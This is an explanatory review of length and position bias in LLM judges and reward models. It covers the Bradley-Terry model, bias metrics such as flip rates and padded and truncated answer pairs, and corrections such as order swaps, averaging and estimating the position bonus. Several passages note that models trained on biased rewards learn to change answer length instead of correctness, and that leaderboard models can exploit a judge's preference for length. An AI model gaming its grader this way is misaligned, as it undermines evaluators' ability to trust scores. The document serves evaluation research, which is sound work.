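# Correcting Length and Position Bias in LLM Judges Without Overcorrecting

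## How LLM judges work and what counts as overcorrection

An LLM judge is a language model that grades other models' answers, either by scoring an answer or by choosing the better of two. Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and costly, and because open-ended requests, such as a travel post about Hawaii or an explanation of inflation, have no answer key for a program to check against. A verdict should depend on how well an answer does what the user asked, but it can also depend on how long the answer is (length bias) and on which of two answers comes first in the prompt (position bias). Researchers have developed corrections for both biases, but a correction can go too far. For example, a judge that used to reward padding may start marking down answers that need to be long.

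### From prompt to verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic forms of judging. In single-answer scoring, the judge reads a question and one answer and returns a number. In pairwise comparison, it reads a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Either form can include a reference solution, which helps most in mathematics, where the judge may otherwise accept a mistake in the answer it is reading. The number of pairs to compare grows quickly with the number of models, from 190 for twenty models to 780 for forty. Single-answer scoring needs fewer judgments, but it can miss small differences between answers, and the scores tend to shift when the judge model changes.

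A prompted judge takes its criteria from its instructions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reproduces the full pairwise prompt for MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions with human verdicts. Under that prompt, the judge must consider depth and level of detail but must not let length influence its evaluation. It can follow both instructions only if it can distinguish detail from padding, and much of the difficulty in correcting for length comes from the need to make that distinction.

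The verdicts have several uses. The AlpacaEval leaderboard gives a fixed set of 805 instructions to a candidate model and a baseline model. A GPT-4 Turbo judge gives the probability that the candidate's answer is better, and the average of those probabilities is the candidate's win rate. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) set out to repair this leaderboard. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates several answers to one request and keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score becomes the reward that a model is trained to increase.

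Of these uses, training is the most vulnerable to length bias, because the model being trained controls the length of its answers. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) states that a reward with a length bias teaches the model to change how long its answers are instead of how correct they are. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) used a prompted GPT-4o judge as the training signal, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. It warns that a weaker judge may accept very long wrong answers as correct and so mislead the training.

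Many training pipelines replace the prompted judge with a reward model. To build one, developers take a language model, attach a small layer that turns its final internal state into a single number r, and train it on pairs in which a person or another model has marked one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. The training raises the probability

$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

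over all the pairs. This is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-odds that one answer beats another equal the difference of their scores. Only differences matter, since adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

*JudgeStealer* (2026) contrasts the two kinds of grader. A prompted judge gets its criteria when it is used and may react to the wording of the prompt and the order of the answers. A reward model learns its criteria from its training data and usually gives no explanation. Its length bias can therefore be traced to that data. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer responses are over-represented among the chosen answers in preference datasets, so length becomes a usable proxy for quality. But a model that scores each answer by itself cannot have position bias between two competing answers. The line between prompted judges and reward models is not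 sharp. *RightDiff* (2026) treats generative reward models, which write out a judgment before giving a preference, as a third family, and *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gave reward models and prompted judges the same test of picking one right answer out of four.

### One equation for both biases

Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, write a pairwise verdict as the sum of three parts. Call the first-shown answer a and the other b. Then

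$$\log\frac{P(a\text{ wins})}{P(b\text{ wins})} = (\theta_a-\theta_b) + c\,(x_a-x_b) + \kappa$$

The left side is the log-odds that a wins. Zero means an even chance, and a positive number favours a. On the right, θ is an answer's quality for the task, which must include any useful content in its extra words. The answer's length is x, and c is how much one extra unit of length changes the log-odds between answers of equal quality. The last term, κ, is a fixed bonus for the answer shown first. A negative κ favours the second answer.

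In an invented example, answer a is better than answer b by 0.8, but a has 150 words and b has 350. Length is measured in hundreds of words, the length coefficient c is 0.5, and the position bonus κ is 0.4. When a comes first, its log-odds of winning are 0.8 − 1.0 + 0.4 = 0.2, which gives it a 55 percent chance. When b comes first, a's log-odds are 0.8 − 1.0 − 0.4 = −0.6, and its chance falls to 35 percent, so the likelier winner depends on the order. Averaging the two log-odds cancels κ and leaves −0.2, or a 45 percent chance for a. The judge still favors the worse answer without position bias because the length term of 1.0 is larger than a's quality lead of 0.8. Removing the length term as well raises a's chance to 69 percent.

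In these terms, position bias is a nonzero κ and length bias is a nonzero c. A negative c is as much a bias as a positive one, because it penalises length that does no harm. The equation simplifies by using the same c for every prompt and giving the five-hundredth extra word the same weight as the fifth. It also makes the two biases look more alike than they are in practice. Swapping two answers leaves their content unchanged, but lengthening an answer means rewriting it, which may change its quality.

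A fixed κ can change which answer is likelier to win only when the other two terms nearly balance (in the example, when their sum lies between −0.4 and 0.4). The early evidence came from such close pairs. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn MT-Bench question twice and asked three judges to compare the two similar answers in both orders. With the default prompt, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65 percent of cases and Claude-v1 in 24 percent. They noted that the answers were sometimes indistinguishable even to people. These figures are therefore weak evidence about pairs with a clear winner. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) described a spurious correlation between reward and length in RLHF reward models. The judges from 2023 are long out of date, and Xu and colleagues find a strong preference for elaborate answers in several cheap judges and little or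 none in most frontier ones.

### Spurious and legitimate length

The clearest example of padding is still a test by Zheng and colleagues. They took 23 MT-Bench answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, and put the rephrased list in front of the original. A five-item list thus became a ten-item list with only five distinct points. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91 percent of cases, and GPT-4 did in 9 percent. The extra length is spurious because it affects the verdict without helping the reader.

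Whether length is legitimate depends on the request, as a conversation in the same paper shows. A user asks how the Federal Reserve's bond purchases affect daily life and wants three examples. One model restates three times that the money supply increases. The other explains the effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. Its answer is several times longer and plainly better. But the conversation's opening question was multiple choice and asked for the answer only, so an equally full explanation would have been a fault there.

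The relationship between length and quality varies from one test set to another. In LLMBar, a set of answer pairs with human verdicts, Xu and colleagues find that people marked the longer answer as better in 56 percent of pairs in the Natural subset. The figure is 13 percent in the Neighbor subset, whose designers gave the worse answer a superficial appeal. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human scores, people tend to score longer summaries higher. A rule that deducts points for length would therefore help a judge on Neighbor but hurt it on SummEval.

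In two studies, word count alone did not explain which answers LLM judges preferred. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits judged quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers qualities that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, estimated by conditional entropy. With a GPT-4 model as judge, answers pasted three times over lost to the originals, which carried the same information. Answers to a prompt for detail beat ordinary answers, which in turn beat concise ones. Xu and colleagues likewise report that obvious filler loses an answer votes, while content-free elaboration in an authoritative tone wins them.

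That finding does not show that the judges are unbiased, because more information improves an answer only if the user has a use for it, and entropy does not measure usefulness. In one example from Hu and colleagues, a user wants to know whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 picks an answer of several hundred words, while the human voter picks the short one. Hu and colleagues also raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50 to 70 percent by prompting it for detailed, relevant and logical responses. The win rate alone does not show how much of that gain came from changes a reader would want.

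Agreement with human graders does not show that a judge's preference for length is harmless either. AlpacaEval's designers did not control for length at first because the people in their data also preferred longer answers. Dubois and colleagues write that once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, models could exploit the judge's preference in ways that probably would not have worked on people.

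### The target of a correction

If some length is legitimate, a correction should remove the effect of length only in certain comparisons. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) proposes that length alone should make no difference to the reward among equally correct answers, and so should never push a wrong answer above a right one. The paper tests reward models against this target with school mathematics problems. Each problem has a concise correct answer, a wrong answer of similar length, and a correct answer that a language model has stretched to almost three times the length. A model that meets the target picks the correct answer over the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long.

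This is different from making scores uncorrelated with length. Suppose a question has ten answers, of which five are complete and correct at 300 words and five are wrong at 100 words. A flawless judge gives the first five a 1 and the others a 0. Its scores correlate perfectly with length, yet its c is zero and it needs no correction. The only linear deduction for length that removes the correlation gives all ten answers the same score, so the scores no longer separate correct answers from wrong ones.

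A biased judge can also look neutral. In the data behind the scoring model of *Unlocking the Critic*, long responses are less often correct, so scores should fall somewhat as length increases. On data like that, a judge that favors long answers could produce scores with no correlation to length, because its bonus for length would offset their lower quality.

The target is easier to apply to mathematics than to essays, because a mathematical solution can get longer without becoming less correct. Padding makes an essay worse to read, and a reader who asked for two sentences may reasonably object to ten, so for essays "correctness" has to mean quality for the task, θ. Nobody can lengthen an essay and be certain that θ hasn't changed. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee) generates pairs of responses meant to separate content quality from verbosity. *Penalizing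 Length* (2025), which deals with automatic scoring of translations, distinguishes adding correct content from changing wordiness while content and quality stay fixed. With either approach, a claim that a judge meets the target is only as reliable as the claim that the paired texts are equal in quality.

### When a correction overshoots

Overcorrection removes more than the bias, so that it penalises good answers for having the feature the judge used to favour. Leaving position aside, the judge in the earlier example has a length bias c of 0.5 in log-odds per hundred extra words. Suppose the longer answer is now better by 0.8 and has 200 more words. Its uncorrected log-odds of winning are 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8, or a probability of 86 percent. Deducting 0.5 per hundred words lowers them to 0.8, or 69 percent, which is the chance its quality warrants. Deducting 1.0 per hundred words lowers them to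 −0.2, and the better answer loses more often than it wins.

Deducting d per unit of length leaves a bias of c − d. If d is less than c, the judge still favors longer answers, and if d is greater than c, it favors shorter ones. Any deduction is an overcorrection for a judge with no length bias. A single deduction can also undercorrect on some tasks and overcorrect on others. If c is 0.8 on essays and zero on arithmetic, a uniform d of 0.4 leaves half the bias on essays and creates a bias toward shorter answers on arithmetic. Similarly, when correcting position bias, subtracting too large an estimate of κ turns a preference for the first answer into a preference for the second.

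Overcorrection can occur without an explicit deduction for length. In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier attempts to remove length bias from reward models lowered their accuracy by neglecting the legitimate influence of length. Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models penalise verbosity so heavily that they rank some concise wrong answers above longer correct ones. The developers of these models had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers.

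## Measuring length and position bias in current judges

Deciding how much to deduct for bias requires an estimate of it, and published estimates differ widely. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found a position bias of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. In a benchmark Lech Mazur announced (LechMazur, 2026), the median judge reversed 45 percent of its decisive verdicts when the order of the two stories was swapped. Much of the gap comes from differences in what they measured and in how closely matched the competing answers were.

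### Flips, noise and net preference

Suppose a judge sees every pair in both orders and must always choose. Let F be the share of pairs on which it picks the first-shown answer both times, and S the share on which it picks the second-shown answer both times. On all other pairs it sticks with the same answer. Then

$$\text{flip rate} = F + S, \qquad \text{net position preference} = F - S$$

The flip rate is the share of pairs whose winner changes when the answers are shown in the opposite order. The net preference is how much more often the judge picks the first answer shown than the second, and it can never be larger than the flip rate. Both are 100 percent for a judge that always picks the first answer, while a judge that picks at random has a flip rate of 50 percent and a net preference of zero.

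A judge with those last two figures may be choosing at random, or it may strongly favor the first answer on some pairs and the second on others. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) reports this kind of pattern in comparisons of résumés and colors, where models favored the first option when all the options were good and later options when quality was lower. To distinguish random choices from opposite preferences that cancel out, a researcher has to send the same prompt again with the answers in the same order.

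Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in a different paper also titled *Judging the Judges*, use three metrics that together cover these cases. Repetition stability is how often a judge repeats its verdict when nothing changes. Position consistency is how often the verdict stays the same when the two answers are swapped, which is one minus the flip rate if there are no ties. Preference fairness describes whether the inconsistent verdicts favor the first answer or the second. The fifteen judges they tested are now old, but the main result has held up. They found high stability across repetitions and concluded that random variation does not explain position bias.

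Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, also found high test-retest reliability alongside position bias in two of 21 newer judges. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a reliability above 0.95, but the share of verdicts they gave to the answer shown first was 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from an even split, respectively. A developer who measured only test-retest reliability would have rated both judges highly.

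A small net preference for one position can hide order effects. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested Jev, a "typed decision model" that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, on pairs of statements from two political science studies. Jev's choice flipped when the order was swapped in 8.8 percent of pairs in the first study and 8.5 percent in the second. Its net lean toward the second-listed statement was 0.036 in probability in the first study, but its net lean in the second was only 0.003. Jev picked the same winner in 98.6 percent of repeated requests, so noise probably accounts for few of the flips in either study. Order still mattered in the second study, but its effects went in different directions and canceled out.

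To remove the noise, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, count how many verdicts change after they swap the order of the answers, or make another edit that should not matter, and subtract the number that change when they resend the original prompt. If 12 verdicts in 100 change after a swap and 5 in 100 change on a plain repeat, the excess is 7 percentage points. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) applies the same subtraction to changes to the judge of the Arena-Hard benchmark. The subtraction matters most for judges that run with random sampling. According to earlier studies that Norman and colleagues cite, judges repeat their verdict more than 95 percent of the time at temperature 0, the least random setting, but as little as 70 percent of the time at temperature 1.

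All of these measures rely on a test set in which the better answer appears first about as often as second. CALM, a collection of bias tests, always showed the better answer first, so a judge biased toward the first answer would have looked accurate. Lukassen and colleagues, who adapted CALM, shuffled the order before using it.

### Padded answers and truncated answers

Lengthening an answer can change its quality, so researchers testing for length bias need pairs of answers for which they already know the right verdict. Soumik constructed two kinds. For each of 50 questions on topics from mathematics to creative writing, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a base answer (64 words on average) and an expansion (178 words on average) that elaborated on it without adding facts. A fair judge should call these pairs ties. For 25 more pairs, Soumik cut comprehensive answers of about 485 words to roughly 40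 percent of their length, always at the end of a sentence, so a fair judge should choose the complete answer.

The score on the expansion pairs is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. If a judge picked the longer answer in 30 of the 50 pairs and the shorter in 8, and called the other 12 ties, its score would be 0.60 − 0.16 = +0.44.

Measuring length bias requires both truncation pairs and expansion pairs. A judge that always picks the longer answer gets every truncation pair right, and so does a judge that picks the more complete answer regardless of length. On the expansion pairs, the first scores +1, while the second scores about zero, or slightly less if it penalises filler. A judge that cannot distinguish good answers from bad could also score zero on the expansion pairs, but it would get only about half the truncation pairs right. A judge that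 always favours short answers would get most of the truncation pairs wrong.

The table shows Soumik's results and those of Norman and colleagues for the same five models. Norman and colleagues used ordinary MT-Bench answers and measured length bias as the correlation between the verdict and the difference in answer length.

| Judge | Expansion score (Soumik) | Truncation accuracy (Soumik) | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) | Distance from an even split between slots (Norman and colleagues) |
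|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 0.88 | 0.001 | 0.057 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 1.00 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.125 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 0.96 | 0.003 | 0.045 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 1.00 | 0.004 | 0.008 |

All five judges nearly always chose the complete answer over the truncated one, so none of them prefers shorter answers regardless of content. On the expansions, Llama and the two Gemini models often favored the longer answer, while the other two did not. Soumik concludes that Llama and the Gemini models favor length regardless of quality, but the data don't support a claim that strong. A judge could choose the complete answer in a truncation pair because it is longer or because it is more complete, so these pairs cannot show that quality played no part, and a score of +0.44 is well short of +1. The evidence that Claude prefers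 short answers is even weaker. Its score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could easily be chance unless most of the verdicts were ties.

In 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, the supposed expansion was shorter than the base answer. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so the base answer counts as the longer one in them. No human graders confirmed that the expansion pairs deserve a tie, and a reader who finds a 64-word answer to a coding question too terse may reasonably prefer one of 178 words.

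The expansion scores are better evidence of length bias than the correlations. Norman and colleagues found no correlation above 0.011 in any of their 21 judges and concluded that verbosity bias is now small, but Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro have large expansion scores despite correlations near zero. A correlation near zero does not rule out a bias, because the correlation also depends on how length and quality are related in the test set.

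### Human baselines and the accuracy gap

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, measures length bias as the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the longer answer minus the share in which people do. On most of its measures, a majority of the twelve judges preferred longer answers more often than people did.

Comparing how often a judge and people choose the longer answer can make ordinary errors look like length bias. On the Neighbor subset of LLMBar, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer in 40 percent of pairs, while people did so in 13 percent, and on that basis they call the judge length-biased. But the judge agreed with people in only 58 percent of pairs. A judge with that accuracy whose errors had nothing to do with length would choose the longer answer in about 44 percent of pairs (0.13 × 0.58 + 0.87 × 0.42), because most of its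 errors would be on pairs where people preferred the shorter one. By that standard, 40 percent is not evidence of a preference for length. Where people usually prefer the longer answer, random errors make a length bias look smaller than it is.

A fairer test for such data is the judge's accuracy when the better answer is longer minus its accuracy when the better answer is shorter. The gap is positive if the judge favors length, negative if it favors brevity, and zero if its errors are unrelated to length. Assuming no ties, the rounded figures for Neighbor imply an accuracy of about 42 percent when the better answer is longer and 60 percent when it is shorter, a gap of −18 points. That does not establish a bias toward brevity either, because the better answer is longer in only about one pair in eight, and those pairs may be harder.

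Lukassen and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal difficulty by using the same questions to test padding on both the better and the worse answer. They used 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers, one written to be clearer and more coherent than the other. GPT-4-Turbo padded the worse answer in one version of each pair and the better answer in another. A judge that rewards padding will make errors when the worse answer is padded, and a judge that punishes padding will make errors when the better answer is padded.

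Five of the study's judges are models from 2026: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open model Qwen3.8-27B. This is one of the few measurements on models from the second half of 2026. The results appear to show that all five are biased when the better answer is padded and none are when the worse answer is padded. If so, current judges penalize padding, whereas the judges of 2023 rewarded it, and deducting more for length would make current judges less accurate when the better answer is the padded one. "Biased" may be too harsh, though. The better answer was better because it was clearer, and padding makes an answer less clear, so some of the changed verdicts may be right.

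### Filler and elaboration

GPT-4o-mini does not show a preference for length on Neighbor, but it preferred empty elaboration in a matched-pair test by Xu and colleagues. They wrote overviews of the Moon from a bank of true and false statements, keeping the number of statements fixed. The terse version of an answer lists its statements, and the elaborated version adds a clause to each that sounds authoritative but says nothing new. When both answers had the same content, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated one every time, even though it penalised obvious filler.

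Word count cannot separate filler from substance, so Xu and colleagues recorded whether an answer was elaborated, not how long it was. A deduction per word would penalise filler that the judge has already marked down, and it would deduct very little for a short, impressive clause. The difference between filler and substance may also explain why Soumik's expansions did so well with some judges, since a language model had written them as elaboration. However, Xu and colleagues name only GPT-4o-mini in this test, and other judges may distinguish filler from substance differently.

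### Why the position figures differ

Soumik's test for position bias puts the same text in both slots and allows the judge to call a tie. A judge that notices the match will call a tie, even if it would favor one slot when forced to choose. The score of at most 0.04 shows that the five judges do not pick a winner between identical texts, but it is weak evidence of how they treat different answers that are almost equally good. Order did affect the same judges on MT-Bench. When Soumik ran both orders and recorded a tie wherever the two verdicts disagreed, ties rose from 4 to 21 percent for GPT-4o and from 4 to 17 percent for Llama, though some of that increase is probably noise.

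Xu and colleagues required their judges to answer A or B, with no option for a tie. They measured position bias as κ, the log-odds that a judge picks the first of two equally good answers. Across fifteen judges, κ ranged from −2.40 for DeepSeek-chat (an 8 percent chance of picking the first answer) to +1.74 for DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B (85 percent), which could barely rank the answers by quality. Among the competent judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest κ, at +1.42 (81 percent), but Norman and colleagues found the same model only 1.5 percentage points from an even split on MT-Bench. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only judge tested both by Soumik and by Xu and colleagues, had a κ of −0.31 (42 percent), based on a single pool of 30 answers.

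A judge's measured position bias depends heavily on the pairs used to test it, even when its position term κ stays the same. A hypothetical judge with a κ of +1 scores zero on Soumik's test if it may call ties and always does so for identical answers. If it must choose between different answers of equal quality, it picks the first 73 percent of the time. That gives a net preference of +0.46 and, if each verdict is an independent draw, a flip rate of 61 percent. If one answer is better by 3 in log-odds, the net preference falls to +0.10 and the flip rate to 13 percent.

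Each judge in Mazur's benchmark compares two lightly edited versions of the same story, which are close by design, then compares them again in the other order. *Ingest*, a set of notes on the benchmark's repository, counts 193 story pairs. A judge may decline to make a decisive choice, and the flip rate covers only the pairs on which it was decisive, which affects comparisons between judges. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 20 percent, but was decisive on only 55 percent of the pairs, so it may have avoided the closest ones.

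On average, the judges picked the first-shown story 63 percent of the time. If a judge with that average also had the median flip rate of 45 percent, about four in five of its flips would favor whichever story came first. Random flips would split evenly between the two positions, so the benchmark is measuring a real bias toward the first. Stories also scored 0.26 points higher on a seven-point scale when they were shown first.

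A model's position bias measured on one task may not hold on another. GPT-5.4 had the highest flip rate in Mazur's benchmark, 66 percent, but in *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in chatbot answers that allows ties, it was the only one of eight judges whose estimated order term was compatible with zero in both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a κ of +0.05 on the Moon overviews, but *BayesJudge* (2026) estimates its position term at about −2.35 on the SummEval summaries. Of the 908 comparisons there that counted as order-biased, Haiku picked the second-shown summary both times in 794 and the first-shown summary both times in one.

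The direction of GPT-4o-mini's position bias even varies. It leaned toward the second answer in both of those tests, but *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that it chose the answer in position A 72 percent of the time. Correcting this judge with a κ estimated on one task could therefore push its verdicts the wrong way on another.

Lukassen and colleagues report that their 2026 judges hardly ever change a verdict when the two answers are swapped, whereas all eight typed decision models they tested do. However, the prompt told every judge to ignore the order, and many of the 439 pairs probably have a clear winner, since they came from training data in which one answer was already marked as preferred and the other as rejected. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its own swap test, which compared a stronger model's answers with a weaker one's. A consistent difference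 in quality can hide a position effect that would appear between answers of similar quality. The swap result for the 2026 judges therefore does not show how they would handle two nearly identical stories.

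## Correcting for position by swapping, averaging and calibration

Suppose one answer is better than another by 0.5 in log-odds, and the judge adds a bonus κ of 0.8 to whichever answer comes first. When the better answer comes first, its log-odds of winning are 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3, a probability of 0.786. When it comes second, they are 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, a probability of 0.426. Without position bias, the probability would be 0.622 in either order. Several methods can recover 0.622, or at least the right winner. They differ in how many times they call the judge and in whether they need its probabilities or only its verdicts.

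### Random order

The method that uses the least compute is to flip a coin for the order of each pair and call the judge once. Over many pairs, each system's answers come first about half the time, so κ favors neither system on average. But each verdict still contains the whole bonus. In the example, the better answer has a 79 or 43 percent chance of winning, depending on the coin flip. This is tolerable for a leaderboard that reports only averages, but it is a bigger problem in best-of-N sampling and in training, where a system acts on each verdict.

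Randomising the order works best when the position effect is already small. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) used LLM judges to rank lists of five answers. Across 15,000 rankings, an answer's chance of being ranked first ranged from 0.179 to 0.224 depending on its position in the list, compared with 0.2 if position had no effect. The researchers then randomised the order separately for every call.

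### Order swaps and the tie rule

An order swap requires two calls per pair, one in each order. The usual way to combine the verdicts, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends, is to accept the verdict if it is the same in both orders and record a tie otherwise. This tie rule needs only the verdicts, so it works with any judge.

For a judge without random noise, it is possible to work out exactly which pairs become ties. Let δ be the first answer's lead over the second, leaving position aside. The first answer's log-odds of winning are δ + κ when it is shown first and δ − κ when it is shown second. A noiseless judge picks it whenever its log-odds are positive. The two verdicts therefore agree only if δ + κ and δ − κ have the same sign, which means that their product is positive:

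$$(\delta+\kappa)(\delta-\kappa)=\delta^2-\kappa^2>0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad |\delta|>|\kappa|$$

The result is a tie whenever the absolute gap is smaller than κ. In the example, the gap is 0.5 and κ is 0.8, so the judge picks whichever answer comes first, and the tie rule discards its correct preference for the better answer.

A tie can be a reasonable verdict on two close answers, but the cutoff here is κ, which is unrelated to how large a difference would matter to a user. Two judges that agree completely about quality will declare ties on different pairs if one has a κ of 0.2 and the other a κ of 2. The ties also fall on the closest pairs, so an evaluator loses the most decisions when comparing two similar systems. In a test on 1,120 answer pairs, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that the verdicts in the two orders conflicted in 25 percent of cases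 for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and in 76 percent for the older Llama3-8B. Under the tie rule, Llama3-8B would decide at most a quarter of the pairs.

If the judge's verdicts are random draws, the effect on win rates depends on how the evaluator treats ties. In the example, assuming independent draws, the better answer wins both times in 33 percent of cases, the worse answer wins both times in 12 percent, and 54 percent are ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives the better answer a win rate of 60.6 percent, which is closer to 50 percent than the correct 62.2. The win rate moves further toward 50 percent as κ grows. At 2.4, the value Xu and colleagues fitted for DeepSeek-chat, it would be 53.9 percent, and a noiseless judge would return only ties.

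Dropping the ties distorts the win rate in the other direction. The better answer wins 73 percent of the decisions that remain, because its odds of winning both times, relative to losing both times, are

$$e^{\delta+\kappa}\cdot e^{\delta-\kappa}=e^{2\delta}$$

If the judge scores answers A and B in both orders, adding the two score differences (A minus B) cancels the position bonus and doubles the quality gap. If pairs whose verdict changes with the order are dropped instead, the judge's accuracy on the remaining pairs is usually higher than on the full set, because the dropped pairs are mostly close ones.

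In *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025) break ties by calling the judge more times. They ran three unnamed models on document-ranking and preference data, judging each pair twelve times in each order and taking a majority vote. The verdict changed in both orders for 0.7 to 6.3 percent of pairs, depending on the model and dataset. For the rest, it never changed in at least one order. They attribute this to the judge's preference and its position bias favoring the same answer in that order. In the other order, they think, the two conflict, so the verdict occasionally changes, and a single change is enough to break the tie in favor of the answer the judge prefers.

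The worked example shows how this can happen. Vardasbi and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which multiplies a judge's log-odds by ten if it gives its verdict immediately. When the better answer comes first, its log-odds rise from 1.3 to 13, and it almost always wins. When it comes second, its log-odds fall from −0.3 to −3, and it wins about 5 percent of the time, which gives it a 44 percent chance of winning at least once in twelve tries.

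Vardasbi and colleagues therefore repeat the swap only while the vote is tied. This took 3.1 to 9.4 calls per pair on average instead of 24, with the same accuracy. A second version uses the judge's stated confidence to stop early on pairs that will probably stay tied. It took 2.4 to 4.7 calls, with slightly lower accuracy. Neither version can break a tie from a fully deterministic judge, because repeating the swap produces the same two contradictory verdicts.

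### Averaging the two orders

If the judge returns probabilities, averaging the two log-odds removes κ exactly:

$$\frac{(\delta+\kappa)+(\delta-\kappa)}{2}=\delta$$

In the example, the average of 1.3 and −0.3 is 0.5, which gives the correct probability of 0.622. The evaluator does not need to know κ, which can differ between pairs as long as it is the same in both runs on a given pair. Averaging leaves any bonus for length in δ.

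Averaging the probabilities instead gives (0.786 + 0.426) / 2 = 0.606. The bonus raises the better answer's chance by 0.164 when it comes first but lowers it by 0.196 when it comes second, so the two effects do not quite cancel. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, worked out the size of the shrinkage. For answers of nearly equal quality, the log-odds of the averaged probability are approximately

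$$\delta\,(1-D^2), \qquad D=\tanh(\kappa/2)$$

where D is the judge's net preference for the first of two equally good answers. With a κ of 0.8, D is 0.38 and the factor is 0.86, which reduces the gap from 0.5 to 0.43. For a judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90 percent of the time, D is 0.8 and only 36 percent of the gap remains. Random order has the same expected win rate as averaged probabilities, and so does the tie rule with ties counted as half, so all three shrink the gap equally. Collecting more pairs does not help, since the shrinkage is not sampling error.

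An evaluator who only wants to know which of two answers a single judge prefers can ignore this shrinkage, because the averaged probability is above one half exactly when δ is positive. The shrinkage matters when the evaluator combines several judges. Some ranking models estimate each judge's "sensitivity", or how strongly its verdicts respond to quality, and give insensitive judges less weight. If the model has no position term, a judge with a strong position bias will look insensitive. In one of the datasets Liu and colleagues analysed, the estimated sensitivity of Llama-4-Scout rose from 0.36 to 0.67 when the model included a position term. An evaluator who used the lower estimate to discard the least sensitive judges could have lost a judge whose position bias was correctable.

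Averaged probabilities also generally do not fit a Bradley–Terry model, as Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *DIAL*. Suppose a judge has a κ of 2 and compares three answers whose qualities are 0, 1 and 2. The averaged probability for each neighboring pair corresponds to a score gap of 0.45, so a Bradley–Terry model requires a gap of 0.90 between the best and worst answers, but their averaged probability corresponds to 1.05. No set of scores reproduces all three probabilities, so the fitted scores depend on which pairs the evaluator compared.

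Averaging also works for graded verdicts, with a loss of precision at the ends of the scale. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores a verdict from +2 ("A much better") to −2 ("B much better"), where A is the first slot. If v₁ is the score with the candidate answer in slot A and v₂ the score with it in slot B, then

$$q=\frac{v_1-v_2}{2}, \qquad b=\frac{v_1+v_2}{2}$$

where q is the preference for the candidate and b the preference for slot A. Suppose a judge says "A slightly better" (+1) in the first order and "A much better" (+2) in the second. Then q is −0.5 and b is 1.5, so the judge mildly prefers the other answer and strongly prefers the first slot. The calculation treats the steps between verdicts as equal and can go wrong near the limits. A judge with a true q of 2 and a true b of 1 ought to return +3 and −1, but the scale stops at +2. The formulas then give a q of 1.5 and a b of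 0.5, which understates both.

### Estimating κ from swapped pairs

An evaluator can also estimate κ without trusted labels and subtract it, instead of canceling it pair by pair. When answer a comes first, the log-odds that the first-shown answer wins are δ + κ. When b comes first, they are −δ + κ. The quality gap δ cancels when the two are added, so half their sum is κ. In the example, the log-odds are 1.3 and 0.3, which gives κ = 0.8. Swapping cannot isolate a length bias in this way, because the longer answer is still longer after the swap.

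With many pairs, the evaluator fits a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts and the order in which the answers appeared. The model has a score for each answer and one position bonus, κ, for the judge. A tie can count as half a win for each answer. The fitted scores give the probability that one answer beats another without the bonus, which is 0.622 in the example. Averaging the probabilities from the two orders would shrink this toward 0.5.

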